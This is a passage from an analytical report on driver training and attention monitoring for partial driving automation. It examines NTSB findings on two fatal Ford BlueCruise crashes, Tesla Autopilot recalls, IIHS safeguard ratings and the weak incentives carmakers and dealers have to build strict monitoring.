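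For the last stage, the researchers recruited people to drive a new electric car, a 2023 Mustang Mach-E that they described as a prototype. Participants drove a simple 107-mile route. The researchers told them to use the partial automation but did not tell them to use the training. Half could watch a video on the car's screen while parked, and the other half received invitations at set points along the route to play short interactive messages. Everyone also had a flip-book on the passenger seat, and cameras in the car recorded what they did.

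More than 80% of those offered the interactive training completed most or all of it, and most of them seemed to be paying attention. Significantly more people said they had used the interactive training than said so of either the video or the flip-book.

The study measured whether people used the training, but did not test whether those who completed it understood the car better or supervised it more carefully. The 80% is also probably higher than a carmaker could expect, because an owner who is late for work can quickly dismiss the same message. The drivers in the study were in no hurry, and they were being filmed on a quiet route in an unfamiliar car that they believed to be a prototype.

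It is also unclear whether people liked the interactivity or just responded to being asked. The car offered the interactive messages while people were driving, but they had to park to watch the video and pick up the flip-book themselves. A video that started automatically the next time the driver parked might do nearly as well, and it would not distract them from the road. The researchers limited the risk of distraction from the interactive messages by choosing places where the road was straight and no traffic was merging. A carmaker would have to find such places on every road where the training might play.

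After the drive, similar shares of participants (66% to 74%) said they would use each type of training if a rental car had it, even though they had just used the types to very different extents. Drivers' stated intentions are evidently a poor guide to which training they will take up.

### Owners' acceptance of monitoring

*Consumer Education and Training for Vehicle Automation* (AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, 2026) calls education "just one means" of getting people to use these systems properly. Driver monitoring can reach owners who never open a tutorial, as long as they leave the monitoring on.

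Subaru's DriverFocus uses an infrared camera above the central screen to detect distraction and drowsiness, whether or not any driving automation is on. In the September 2024 survey by Cox and colleagues, 87% of owners said they had it on for most or all of their drives, and 70% wanted it in their next car. Among those who used it, 64% agreed that it encouraged them to drive better. David Harkey of IIHS called this acceptance "a bit surprising and very encouraging" in *Subaru owners see value in driver attention system* (IIHS, 2025).

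Subaru e-mailed the survey behind these figures to 200,000 owners, and only 1.7% completed it. Of the respondents, 69% were over 60. Cox and colleagues point out that older people are less likely to drive while distracted or drowsy, so they probably get fewer alerts and have less reason to be annoyed. Owners who used the system only sometimes or less were far less enthusiastic. Only 39% wanted it again, and 67% found the alerts annoying, compared with 41% of regular users. If the owners who ignored the e-mail are more like this group, acceptance is much lower than the headline figures suggest.

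The default setting also helps to explain the 87%. In most cases the system turns back on whenever the car starts, unless the driver has registered a profile and switched monitoring off there. Only 4% of owners with a profile had done so, mostly because of annoyance or too many alerts. Of those who explained their choice, 8% (about 11 people) cited privacy. But people who strongly dislike being filmed may have avoided buying the car or ignored an e-mail from its maker.

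Some of the annoyance comes from misunderstanding what the system is for. Of the drivers who had received a distraction alert, 43% felt that most or all of their alerts had sounded when they were not distracted. Yet when asked what they had been doing at those times, 37% mentioned adjusting or looking at the navigation, radio or climate controls, which the system should detect. Another 52% mentioned changing lanes. DriverFocus suppresses distraction alerts while the indicator is on, so many of these drivers had probably not signalled. Cox and colleagues suggest giving buyers examples of what triggers an alert. This would be cheap to add to any training and might keep some drivers from switching the system off.

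Owners of cars with Level 2 systems also approve of monitoring in principle. In the 2021 survey by Mueller and colleagues, 56% or 57% of each brand's owners called attention reminders extremely helpful for getting drivers to pay attention, and 43% to 45% said the same of lockouts. But the question was about drivers in general, and people may approve of a reminder for others that they ignore themselves. Some owners had received a reminder while doing something else, and Mueller and colleagues asked them whether it had changed their habits. About a third of the Nissan and Tesla owners said they now did such things less often. Among the Super Cruise owners, 7% said they did them less often and 10% said they did them more often.

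## Crash and defect investigations

Owners mostly say they approve of driver monitoring, but their opinions are little evidence of how it performs just before a crash. Some of the best evidence comes from the NTSB's report on two fatal BlueCruise crashes in 2024. In both crashes the monitoring was working, and in the last 30 seconds before impact the driver received an alert to look at the road. Each Mustang Mach-E then hit a stationary vehicle at more than 70 mph, and neither the driver nor the car braked or steered to avoid it.

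The NTSB determines the probable cause of a crash and recommends changes, but it does not assign blame and cannot order anyone to act. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, separately investigates possible defects and can seek a recall.

### The last five seconds in San Antonio

On the evening of 24 February 2024, a 44-year-old man was driving home to Houston on Interstate 10 in hands-free mode at about 75 mph, following directions on the central screen to a charging station. His car hit a Honda CR-V that was stopped in his lane. The Honda's driver, who died in the crash, had a blood alcohol level about four times the Texas legal limit, but the NTSB could not establish why the car had stopped.

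The road was straight, dry and lit, with a clear view of the Honda for the last 1,300 feet (about 400 metres), or 12 seconds at the Ford's speed. At least some of the Honda's rear lights were probably on. Another driver, whose car had no cruise control, had changed lanes to avoid the Honda between 5 and 15 seconds before the crash.

The Ford's monitoring system recorded the direction of the driver's gaze five times a second. A single 0.2-second glance at the road normally resets BlueCruise's five-second timer. The table shows the recorded glances, with the timer readings and distances calculated from them.

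| Driver looks at | Duration | Timer at the end | Distance left to the Honda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central screen | 1.4 s | 1.4 s | 120 m |
| Road | 0.4 s | 0 | 107 m |
| Central screen | 1.6 s | 1.6 s | 53 m |
| Road | 0.4 s | 0 | 40 m |
| Central screen | 1.0 s | 1.0 s | 7 m |
| Road | 0.2 s | 0 | Impact |

The driver looked away for four of the five seconds, but the timer never came near its limit. The first look may have begun before the recording, but it was too short to trigger an alert. The system classified him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence. Each look at the screen was within the two-second limit in the American guidelines, so even a single-glance limit much stricter than Ford's would not have detected this pattern.

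The glances at the road were probably too short to be useful. In a laboratory study that the NTSB cites (Wolfe and others, 2019), people could detect an obvious hazard from less than half a second of video, but half of the clips contained one. When Kosovicheva and others (2022) put hazards in only 1% of scenes, people missed 57% of the hazards after a brief view. A driver on a quiet motorway at night has even less reason to expect a stationary car.

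The driver probably had time to stop only if he braked after the first of his three glances. Hard braking from 75 mph takes about 70 metres, and the Honda was 120 metres away when he first looked up, so he had about 1.5 seconds to reach the brake. In a simulator study by Horrey and Wickens that the NTSB cites, drivers took an average of 1.5 seconds to respond to a hazard after a short look inside the car, and 2 seconds after a look of more than 1.6 seconds. By the second glance, he could have avoided the crash only by steering. He told the police that he "saw a black thing, and that's about all."

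### Would a stricter timer have helped?

The driver had already received two alerts, 29 and 8 seconds before impact. Before each alert, he had looked away for at least five seconds and possibly eight. The duration is uncertain because the stored data do not distinguish between two versions of the alert. The NTSB adds both periods to the four seconds in the table and concludes that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds.

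That sum is slightly too high for a 30-second window, because the first alert came 29 seconds before impact and most of the look that triggered it happened before the window began. The last 30 seconds include about 1 second of that look, 5 to 8 seconds of the second, and the final 4 seconds, for a total of 10 to 13 seconds. He may have looked away for longer, since the data do not cover the whole period.

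Either total reaches Euro NCAP's limit of 10 seconds in 30. A timer that added up his glances and never reset would have reached the limit by the second alert at the latest and stayed there until the crash. The car could then have classified him as distracted during the last five seconds, instead of attentive.

But a two-second look at the road can reset Euro NCAP's count, and the record does not show whether the driver took one. He had ample time to do so, since at least 13 seconds passed between the first alert and the start of the second long look. If he also looked at the road for two seconds just after the second alert, the count could have been as low as four seconds when he hit the Honda.

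The second alert gives a stronger reason to doubt that a better timer would have saved the Honda driver. It combined a chime with a visual warning when the Honda was about 270 metres ahead and already in view. The BlueCruise driver looked up long enough to clear the alert, then went back to the screen. Another chime might have had the same result. BlueCruise slows the car only if the driver keeps ignoring the alerts, and this driver kept responding to them. A system that slowed the car after repeated lapses, even if the driver looked up each time, would have had a better chance of saving the Honda driver.

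The NTSB recommended that Ford detect when short glances away from the road add up, and time its alerts to minimise how long drivers look away. Detecting repeated glances would catch distraction that the monitoring now misses, but how much it would help depends on what the car does when a driver reaches the limit.

### A phone in front of the road

Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m. on 3 March, a 23-year-old woman was driving a Mach-E through a work zone on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Mach-E hit the Elantra at 72 mph. Both men died, one while standing beside the cars and the other while getting out of his.

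The monitoring system recorded the Ford driver looking through the windscreen throughout the last five seconds before impact, and classified her as attentive with high confidence. But an image it stored from two seconds before impact shows her forearms resting on the steering wheel and her left hand holding a dark, rectangular object at the top of the wheel, with her thumb wrapped around it.

The NTSB tested whether the driver could have been looking at a phone when the system recorded him as looking at the road. Investigators put a man of similar height in the same model of car, positioned him to match the image, and asked him to look at several points with and without a phone in his hands.

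| Where he looked | How the system classified it |
|---|---|
| Top of the steering wheel, no phone | Instruments |
| Windscreen | Windscreen |
| Just below the windscreen, no phone | Instruments |
| Phone held upright at the top of the wheel | Windscreen |
| Phone held sideways at the top of the wheel | Windscreen |

The system estimated the direction of his gaze reasonably well, but it wrongly counted any gaze toward the windscreen as looking at the road. The camera sits on the steering column and faces the driver, so it cannot see an object held between the top of the wheel and the windscreen. A phone held there can block the driver's view of the road while barely changing the direction of the driver's gaze.

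The test involved only one person in a parked car, but that is enough to show that the software can make this error. Any driver of a car with the same camera and software could presumably cause it. A driver might discover the position by accident, because it is the only place to hold a phone without setting off the alerts. The NTSB suspects that this driver was using the position to avoid the alerts. She had received one 26 seconds before the crash.

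The evidence that she was looking at a phone is good but not conclusive. Phone records show no call or text message at the time of the crash, but they would not show most app use, and neither the police nor the NTSB could examine the phone. She may also have been looking past the phone at the road and still failed to react, as some of the sober drivers on Volvo's test track did.

### Alcohol and speed

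The NTSB estimated from a hospital blood test that the Philadelphia driver's blood alcohol was 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL at the time of the crash. Pennsylvania presumes impairment at 0.08. A second test detected the active ingredient of cannabis, but nobody recorded when the sample was taken, so the result is weak evidence of her condition while driving.

The car could not detect that she was drunk. Ford designed the monitoring camera to detect distraction, not drowsiness or impairment. A separate Ford feature checks for drowsiness by measuring how unsteadily the driver steers, so the car loses one of its few ways to assess the driver's condition when BlueCruise is on.

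The Ford's speed left both its driver and its automated systems less time to respond. It was travelling at 72 mph in a work zone with a 45 mph limit. Given the bend and slope of the road, the Elantra was visible from at least 524 feet (160 metres) away, a distance the Ford would cover in 5 seconds at 72 mph and 7.9 seconds at the limit. Allowing for hard braking, a driver would have had about 3 seconds to react at 72 mph and nearly 7 at 45 mph. The real margin was smaller, because another car was ahead of the Ford in the same lane until shortly before the crash. That car's driver swerved around the stopped cars, lost control and hit the roadside barriers, so the hazard was difficult even for somebody who reacted in time.

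Ford sells a version of cruise control that follows speed limits, but BlueCruise works without it. Drivers can also set this cruise control to exceed the limit by up to 20 mph, so it would still have allowed 65 mph in this work zone. The NTSB named the weak connection between the two systems as a contributing cause.

Emergency braking did not help either. The Ford's sensors detected the stationary Elantra only 0.4 seconds before impact, and the system assigned it a confidence level of 0, when the brakes need a 5 to activate. At 45 mph, the car would have been within the speed range in which safety organisations test such systems, and the NTSB thinks the system would have been more likely to warn the driver sooner or reduce the force of the crash.

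The NTSB did not estimate how much alcohol, the phone and speed each contributed to the crash, and the evidence would not support doing so. Either alcohol or the phone alone could have led the driver to hit the Elantra. Lower speed is the change whose benefit depends least on the driver's condition.

Better emergency braking has the same advantage. From September 2029, a federal standard will require most new cars to avoid stationary vehicles at up to 62 mph, including at night, and to brake for them at up to 90 mph. The NTSB calculated that a car that barely met the 62 mph requirement could have slowed from 74 to about 39 mph before hitting the Honda in San Antonio. It cites research that puts the risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision at about 76% at 74 mph and under 1% at 39 mph. The standard does not set a minimum reduction in speed above 62 mph, so real cars may slow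 down less than the NTSB calculated.

### What the drivers knew

The NTSB is sceptical of relying on drivers' knowledge. BlueCruise lets drivers speed, which leaves them to judge how well emergency braking works at night, at high speed and with stationary vehicles. The NTSB says that expecting drivers to understand all this is "not an effective safety strategy". It prefers systems that keep drivers engaged by design.

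The NTSB also says that unfamiliarity with the system was not a factor in either crash, or in the earlier partial-automation crashes it had investigated. Its evidence does not fully support that claim for these two crashes. It never interviewed the Philadelphia driver and could not establish how well she knew the car, which belonged to someone with the same surname. She told the police that the car was in "auto drive" and travelling at no more than 64 mph.

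The San Antonio driver had bought his car new and driven it nearly 12,000 miles. He declined to be interviewed, so the NTSB inferred from this history and from what he told Ford after the crash that he was familiar with BlueCruise. But he could have driven the car for years without learning that its cruise control ignores stationary vehicles at motorway speed.

Better training might therefore still have helped, but it would have had to change what drivers did before they needed to brake. The San Antonio driver had not seen the stalled Honda, so knowing that the car ignores stalled vehicles would not have helped him brake for it. That knowledge could have helped only by persuading him, some minutes earlier, that reading directions at 75 mph was as risky with BlueCruise on as without it.

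Knowledge can also persuade a driver not to use a feature at all. In *Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes*, NTSB chair Homendy says she uses adaptive cruise control in her own Subaru but avoids its lane centring because "I know my own limitations: I will get distracted." She knows far more about these crashes than any training course could teach, and although she does not trust that knowledge to keep her attentive, it did change which features she uses.

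### Earlier crashes with Tesla's Autopilot

The Ford crashes resemble several earlier ones involving Tesla's Autopilot. The first fatal crash with partial automation in the United States happened near Williston, Florida, in May 2016, when a Tesla hit a lorry. Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the trip, and the NTSB found that the car had detected the driver's hands turning the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. He may have held it for longer, but too lightly for the car to detect. Even so, the car kept driving for most of the trip without evidence that he was paying attention.

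Two crashes followed in California in 2018. A Tesla hit a stationary fire engine in Culver City, and another hit a crash barrier in Mountain View, killing its driver. He had been playing a game on his phone, which the NTSB calls a clear example of intentional misuse. A fatal crash with a lorry in Delray Beach, Florida, in March 2019 closely resembled the one in Williston. According to Homendy, overreliance on automation played a role in all four crashes.

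After these crashes, the NTSB asked carmakers for two main safeguards: a better way of checking attention than force on the steering wheel, and limits that stop drivers from using the system on roads it was not built for. Ford did not yet make Level 2 cars, so the NTSB did not ask it, but BlueCruise has a version of both safeguards. It tracks the driver's gaze with a camera and allows hands-free driving only on mapped motorways.

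The newer crashes are therefore more informative about current designs. A camera would probably have detected the Mountain View driver's phone if he was holding it in his lap, but not necessarily if he was holding it at the top of the wheel. The restriction to mapped motorways kept the Fords off unsuitable roads, but both hit stationary vehicles on roads Ford had approved.

BlueCruise also has cooperative steering, but neither driver was using it as intended. The San Antonio driver was not touching the wheel, and the Philadelphia driver seemed to be leaning on it. The NTSB notes that cooperative steering can discourage overreliance only in systems that require hands on the wheel. A carmaker that offers hands-free driving loses most of that benefit.

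### The Autopilot recall

In December 2023, Tesla agreed to recall two million vehicles to add safeguards to Autopilot, Shepardson of Reuters reports. The remedy was a software update, so owners did not have to visit a garage. The update made visual alerts more prominent, simplified switching automatic steering on and off, and added checks when drivers used it away from motorways. Drivers who repeatedly failed to show that they were paying attention would temporarily lose access to automatic steering.

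NHTSA closed the investigation behind the recall in April 2024. It had found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers seemed to have played a part, and a wide gap between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. This matters for design because NHTSA could seek a recall even if Autopilot had not malfunctioned, on the grounds that its controls did too little to prevent misuse that Tesla could have foreseen.

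At the same time, NHTSA opened a second investigation, into whether the recall had worked. Some cars had crashed after receiving the update, and NHTSA's first tests of updated cars had raised concerns. Part of the remedy took effect only if the owner opted in, and drivers could easily reverse it. Making a safeguard optional probably limits how much it helps the drivers who most need it, because a driver who finds alerts annoying is unlikely to opt in to more of them.

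Crashes after an update do not prove that the update failed, because one that prevented half of such crashes would still leave the other half. To measure an update's effect, NHTSA would need crash rates for comparable driving with and without it. But a recall has to reach every affected car, so even if Tesla had updated randomly chosen cars first, the comparison might have lasted only a few weeks. That is probably too short to detect a change in serious crashes.

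Drivers could find more prominent alerts easier to notice and still learn to respond to them without watching the road more, as in the month-long Autopilot study by Mueller and colleagues. Suspending drivers' access to the system is more promising, as long as they understand why they have lost it.

### Ford's reply and the open investigations

Ford responded to the NTSB's findings by pointing out that one of the two drivers was impaired by alcohol. Shepardson reports that the company promised to take the recommendations "under serious consideration". The point about alcohol applies to the Philadelphia crash, but police who checked the Ford driver in San Antonio at the scene found no sign of intoxication. According to Homendy, both crashes would still have happened with Ford's updated version of BlueCruise.

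In letters sent on 14 April 2026, the NTSB asked Ford to reply within 90 days. It wants BlueCruise to have better monitoring, to allow less speeding where the road or traffic is complex, and to work only when emergency braking is on. Drivers can currently switch emergency braking off.

NHTSA's investigation could have more direct consequences. The agency opened a preliminary evaluation of BlueCruise on 25 April 2024, after learning of the two fatal crashes, and upgraded it to an engineering analysis in January 2025. *NHTSA Expands Investigation Into Ford's BlueCruise Hands-Free Tech* (Hope, 2025) describes this stage as essentially one step away from a recall. The analysis covers 129,222 vehicles from model years 2021 to 2024, according to *NHTSA escalates probe into Ford's BlueCruise following fatal crashes* (CBT News).

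The scope includes the driver as well as the car. Teslarati quotes NHTSA's aim of evaluating "drivers’ ability to respond to scenarios that exceed system limitations". NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA25001-01* (2025), a letter to Ford that June, mentions four frontal collisions, two of them fatal. At the end of March 2026, NHTSA had three pending investigations into BlueCruise, and none had led to a recall announcement.

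### Why case reports cannot give crash rates

A single crash can prove that a failure is possible, and a test like the one with the phone can show that it is repeatable, but neither shows how often it happens. Since 2021, NHTSA has tried to collect broader data by ordering carmakers to report serious crashes in which a Level 2 system was on at any point in the 30 seconds beforehand. The order covers crashes that involve a death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, a towed vehicle, or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user.

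By December 2025, Tesla had reported 2,439 crashes, about 85% of the total, while Ford had reported 35. These counts alone don't establish how the risks of Autopilot and BlueCruise compare, because they don't account for miles driven and depend heavily on how each company learns of crashes. In 83% of Tesla's reports, the company learned of the crash from data sent by the car. Ford's cars also send data, but it doesn't include whether an airbag has deployed.

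Ford learned about the San Antonio crash two weeks later, when the driver wrote about it on an internet forum that Ford staff monitor. It learned about the Philadelphia crash a month later, from the NTSB. Since Ford took that long to learn of two fatal crashes, it has probably never heard of many less serious ones. A carmaker that collects little data can therefore look safer than one that collects a lot. The NTSB concludes that the national figures are probably incomplete.

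Even a crash that investigators know about may not be identified as involving automation. In San Antonio, the module that should have recorded what BlueCruise detected stored nothing. Ford suggested the module had lost power, although the car's hazard lights were still flashing after the crash. In Philadelphia, the same type of module kept only the last two seconds before impact. Without Ford's help and special tools to read the data, nobody outside the company could have established that BlueCruise was on.

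Crash investigations don't include the crashes that good design prevented. Suppose 100 distracted drivers are each heading for a stationary car, and an alert makes 95 of them look up in time. Investigators will study the other five and conclude, correctly, that the alert failed in each case. They would see the same five crashes if the alert were useless and only five drivers had been in danger. To tell these cases apart, they would need records of near misses that show how often an alert sounded with something in the road ahead and what the driver did next. Carmakers are best placed to collect these records because their cars already detect the driver's gaze and, less reliably, the obstacle.

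## Why manufacturers' incentives for safe interface design are weak

A carmaker could learn which alerts work by studying its near misses. It would have to pay for the study and for any stricter monitoring that followed, while much of the benefit would go to people in other cars. Economists call harm to people outside a sale an externality. Externalities are one of several reasons a carmaker may sell weaker safeguards than it knows how to build.

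### A worked example

In an example with invented figures, stricter monitoring costs a carmaker $150 per car: $50 in parts and $100 in lost profit, because some buyers choose a rival with more lenient alerts. The monitoring prevents $400 of harm from crashes over the car's life. Society gains at least $250 per car, even if the whole $150 is a loss to society.

The carmaker compares the $150 cost of monitoring with the share of the harm it would bear itself, through lawsuits, recalls, a worse reputation and the lower price people pay for a car they know to be dangerous. If it bears 20% of the harm, monitoring saves it only $80, so it declines. It would break even if it bore 37.5% (150/400).

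| Situation | Cost to the carmaker | Gain to the carmaker | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| It bears 20% of the harm | $150 | $80 | Declines |
| It bears 40% of the harm | $150 | $160 | Adopts |
| It bears 20%, but the camera is already in the car | $100 | $80 | Declines |
| It bears 20%, and all its rivals adopt too | $50 | $80 | Better off by $30 |
| It bears 20%, and adopting earns a safety rating worth $100 in profit | $150 | $180 | Adopts |

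If all carmakers adopted the monitoring, buyers could not avoid it by switching brands, and every company would be better off. But any one company could then loosen its alerts and take $100 in profit from its rivals, while bearing only $80 in costs from the extra harm. Carmakers might therefore welcome a rule that applied to all of them, even though none would follow it alone.

Buyers' ignorance can matter more than the externality. Suppose half of the $400 is harm to people in the car. A buyer who knew this should be willing to pay up to $200 more for the monitoring, which would cover its cost without any lawsuits. But buyers won't pay extra for good monitoring if they can't tell it from bad.

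### What buyers can find out

Most people could not compare two monitoring systems in a showroom. An attentive driver on a short test drive may never trigger a reminder, let alone a lockout. The system can also change after the sale. Quartz reports that Consumer Reports, an American product-testing organisation, found that Tesla's Autopilot in 2015 warned drivers after about three minutes without force on the wheel. Tesla later cut this to 30 seconds, but the interval kept changing between software updates.

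Buyers hear carmakers' safety claims but can't check them. In a letter to NHTSA published by Senator Markey's office (2026), lawmakers asked whether the agency had independently evaluated Tesla's claims that Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, its more capable Level 2 system, is seven or ten times safer than human driving. Senator Markey's office calls this kind of information asymmetry "a classic market failure". The economist George Akerlof described the problem in the used-car market in 1970. Buyers who can't tell good cars from bad will pay only for average quality, so sellers of good cars can't get what their cars are worth.

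Independent ratings ought to strengthen these incentives. In March 2024, IIHS graded the safeguards of 14 Level 2 systems and rated none of them good (*First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*, 2024). Lexus's Teammate was rated acceptable, General Motors' Super Cruise and Nissan's hands-free ProPILOT Assist 2.0 were marginal, and the other 11 were poor. The table shows four of the areas IIHS tested.

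| Area | Main requirements | Systems that met them all |
|---|---|---|
| Driver monitoring | Notice a covered camera or face, a driver looking down, and hands that are off the wheel or busy | 0 of 14 |
| Attention reminders | Give two kinds of alert within 10 seconds, then a third kind or a slowdown within 20 | 4 of 14 |
| Emergency procedure | Slow the car within 35 seconds, call for help, and lock the driver out for the rest of the drive | 1 of 14 |
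| Safety features | Work only with seat belts fastened and emergency braking and lane departure prevention on | 3 of 14 |

Ford's two systems met all the requirements for reminders and nearly met those for monitoring, but got poor ratings overall. They did not detect when the driver's hands were busy, which IIHS tests in hands-free systems with a foam block about the size of a phone. IIHS published this result nine days after the Philadelphia crash, in which the Ford driver was probably holding a phone.

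The cost of parts explains only some of the poor grades. The Mercedes had no camera facing the driver, and adding one costs money. But in every area at least one system did well, and IIHS thought carmakers could fix some faults with a software update. Genesis's systems took no emergency action if the driver ignored repeated warnings. A car with adaptive cruise control can already slow itself down, so leaving this out was mostly a software choice.

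IIHS expected rapid improvement, but it does not seem to have published a second round of safeguard ratings, though IIHS (2026) was still announcing new vehicle ratings in October 2026. The original grades are probably out of date, since some carmakers were already changing their software in 2024 and the Tesla systems that IIHS tested predated the December 2023 recall.

Carmakers did much better on a new IIHS test of front crash prevention, which includes runs at up to 43 mph. According to IIHS, more than 70% of the 85 model year 2025 vehicles it evaluated earned good or acceptable ratings, even before it required the test for its annual safety award. The safeguard ratings do not seem to count towards that award, which may partly explain the difference. But emergency braking had also been rated for about a decade, and carmakers had a federal standard to prepare for.

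Buyers may not learn much more by consulting several ratings. Consumer Reports has rated Level 2 systems since 2023, and the NTSB notes that Consumer Reports and IIHS assess some of the same cars differently. Both rated Ford's BlueCruise favourably compared with its competitors, but in the IIHS ratings it was only among the better of the systems graded poor.

### How stars reward monitoring

Euro NCAP includes driver monitoring in a car's overall star rating, so buyers who choose a five-star car over a four-star one favour monitoring even if they have never heard of it. According to the NTSB, a car needs a system that tracks the driver's eyes or head to get a top rating.

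Because stars depend on point thresholds, a few points can be worth a lot or nothing. Suppose that five stars took 70 points and a car had 66 without good monitoring (both numbers are invented). If monitoring added the missing four points, it would be worth as much to the carmaker as the fifth star. A car that already had 75 points would gain no star from the extra points, but it would still need monitoring because Euro NCAP also makes it a condition of the top rating. In the worked example, a fifth star would change the carmaker's decision if it added just over $70 in profit per car.

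Euro NCAP can also withhold points for alerts that drivers would find unacceptable, so a company that wants the points has to reduce both false alarms and missed distractions.

The main weakness of Euro NCAP's test is that carmakers have little reason to do more than it requires. The test requires systems to detect a phone held at the top of the steering wheel, which the Ford in Philadelphia could not do, but it does not require an alert for a driver who keeps looking back at the road just long enough to reset the count.

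American star ratings do not reward manufacturers for driver monitoring. In 2022 NHTSA asked for comments on a ten-year plan for the ratings. The plan included driver monitoring among emerging technologies, and the NTSB replied that these were "far from novel technologies" and that other countries already rated them.

### Complaints come sooner than crashes

Owners can complain online the same day they get needless alerts, but they may never know that an alert saved them from a crash. Serious crashes are also rare, so a carmaker that makes its alerts less frequent will see the complaints stop long before it can tell whether more people are getting hurt.

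Tesla has eased its driver monitoring in response to such complaints. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla eases driver monitoring system in latest FSD update* reports that in 2025, FSD version 13.2.9 became less sensitive to brief glances away from the road. The release notes did not mention the change, but owners noticed it, and Ashok Elluswamy, a Tesla vice-president, called it "much needed". Teslarati's *Tesla seems to have fixed one of Full Self-Driving's most annoying features* describes an apparent further easing after owners complained of alerts while adjusting the climate controls.

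There is a safety case for some of this. Not Tesla App's *Tesla Confirms Reduced Driver Monitoring on FSD v13.2.9* argues that strict alerts led most drivers to switch FSD off and type in their destination while driving manually, which is more dangerous. "Most" is a guess, but the behaviour is plausible, and typing while steering by hand is surely riskier than typing while the car keeps its lane. The argument supports tolerating a short look at the screen, but not letting such looks add up, as they did before the San Antonio crash.

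In December 2025, somebody asked Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, whether drivers could text while using version 14.2.1 of Tesla's software. He answered, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes." Fortune (2025) reports that safety experts called this illegal. Musk's answer suggests that the software tolerates texting in light traffic, though confirming this would require testing when the alerts appear.

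NHTSA has objected to other changes. In July 2023 it questioned Tesla about an Autopilot setting that let drivers go for long periods without a prompt to turn the wheel, according to InsideEVs. In a later letter, NHTSA raised the concern that a Tesla function encouraged drowsy drivers to switch FSD on, although Tesla's manuals require an attentive driver at all times. Inviting tired drivers to use lane centring could persuade them to keep going instead of stopping, though it may well also help a driver who is about to nod off, as Euro NCAP assumes in its rules for sleeping drivers.

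These examples all come from Tesla, which has tightened its alerts at other times, notably in the 2023 recall. Victor and colleagues also loosened their reminders after drivers commented on them, so carmakers are not the only ones who give way to annoyance.

Stricter alerts also reduce some of the convenience that sells the system. TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026) describes owners who rarely drive without it and would presumably notice every extra alert. Tesla recently promoted Full Self-Driving to older people in an advertisement featuring a 93-year-old, although the fine print requires the driver to watch the road. Osmonbekov's *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer* (2026) points out that the people who most need such help may be least able to supervise it.

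However, buyers will pay only so much for convenience, as BMW found with its Level 3 system. A system can also combine hands-free driving with good safeguards, since both of the systems that IIHS rated marginal allow hands-free driving.

### Why dealers may skip the training

Dealers have little financial incentive to train buyers. If a lesson took 45 minutes, like the online course at Southampton, and a salesperson's time cost $40 an hour (an invented figure), each lesson would cost the dealer $30. That is small compared with the price of a car, but the buyer has already agreed to buy it, so the lesson brings in little, and explaining where the system fails could put the sale at risk. The dealer also saves nothing if the lesson prevents a crash two years later.

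This would help to explain the poor information that salespeople gave in the blind interviews around Boston, though they may not have known better. The time needed to teach buyers is also a weak excuse for carmakers, who could put a tutorial on the car's screen. Once the tutorial was written, showing it to another buyer would cost carmakers almost nothing, though it would still take the buyer's time.

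### Who is hurt and who pays

The two BlueCruise crashes killed three people, all from the vehicles the Fords hit, while both Ford drivers had minor injuries. Buyers who cared only about their own safety would have little reason to pay to prevent such crashes. But the Mountain View crash killed the Tesla's driver, so customers bear some of the harm too. A handful of investigations isn't enough to tell how large their share is.

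Insurance could shift some of the cost of the remaining harm to buyers, because owners of cars that injure other people should eventually pay higher premiums. But this would encourage better monitoring only if insurers knew which systems prevent claims, and they do not even record whether the automation was on.

The remaining incentive is liability in court. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, and bent down to look for a dropped phone. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and injuring Dillon Angulo. In August 2025, a Miami jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that the jury awarded $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive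 damages, and that the trial judge upheld the verdict.

The $42.6 million is Tesla's 33% share of the compensation, so the jury put the whole harm at about $129 million. A carmaker that always paid 33% of the harm would stay below the 37.5% at which monitoring pays for itself in the worked example, even if every victim sued and won. With punitive damages, Tesla owes almost 1.9 times the harm. A carmaker that paid at that rate after one crash in five, and nothing after the rest, would bear about 38% of the harm on average. Whether lawsuits encourage better design may therefore depend mostly on punitive damages and on how often victims win.

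Tesla has appealed *Benavides v. Tesla* to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, where the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the case as pending. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the punitive award has no basis because the jury held the driver primarily responsible. Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to overturn the judgment or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That limit would reduce the total to about $170 million.

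The plaintiffs argued that the car should have had camera-based monitoring, a block on using Autopilot where the crash happened, and automatic braking for hazards outside its lane. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which several other business groups joined, argues that none of these features was customary in the industry in 2019. Florida law judges a product by the state of the art when it was made. The brief also argues that braking for hazards outside the lane would cause more false braking, and that the driver, McGee, was overriding the car's assistance by pressing the accelerator.

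The point about the accelerator is strong, because better monitoring might have alerted McGee without stopping the car. The argument from custom is weaker. The NTSB had asked six carmakers in 2017 to improve monitoring and limit where their systems would work. If a carmaker can defend itself by showing that its competitors were no better, none of them has much reason to improve first.

The Chamber also argues that nobody needs a warning that distracted driving is dangerous, but the danger is apparently not obvious to many people once the car is steering. In the 2021 survey by Mueller and colleagues, owners were far more likely to call texting safe with the system on than with it off.

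The brief argues more broadly that such verdicts will scare companies away from safety technology. They might, if carmakers had to pay for harm that their systems did not cause. But the claims and crash data show no clear safety benefit from Level 2 systems, so a carmaker that withheld lane centring might deprive people mainly of convenience. The risk to safety is greater for emergency braking, which prevents crashes.

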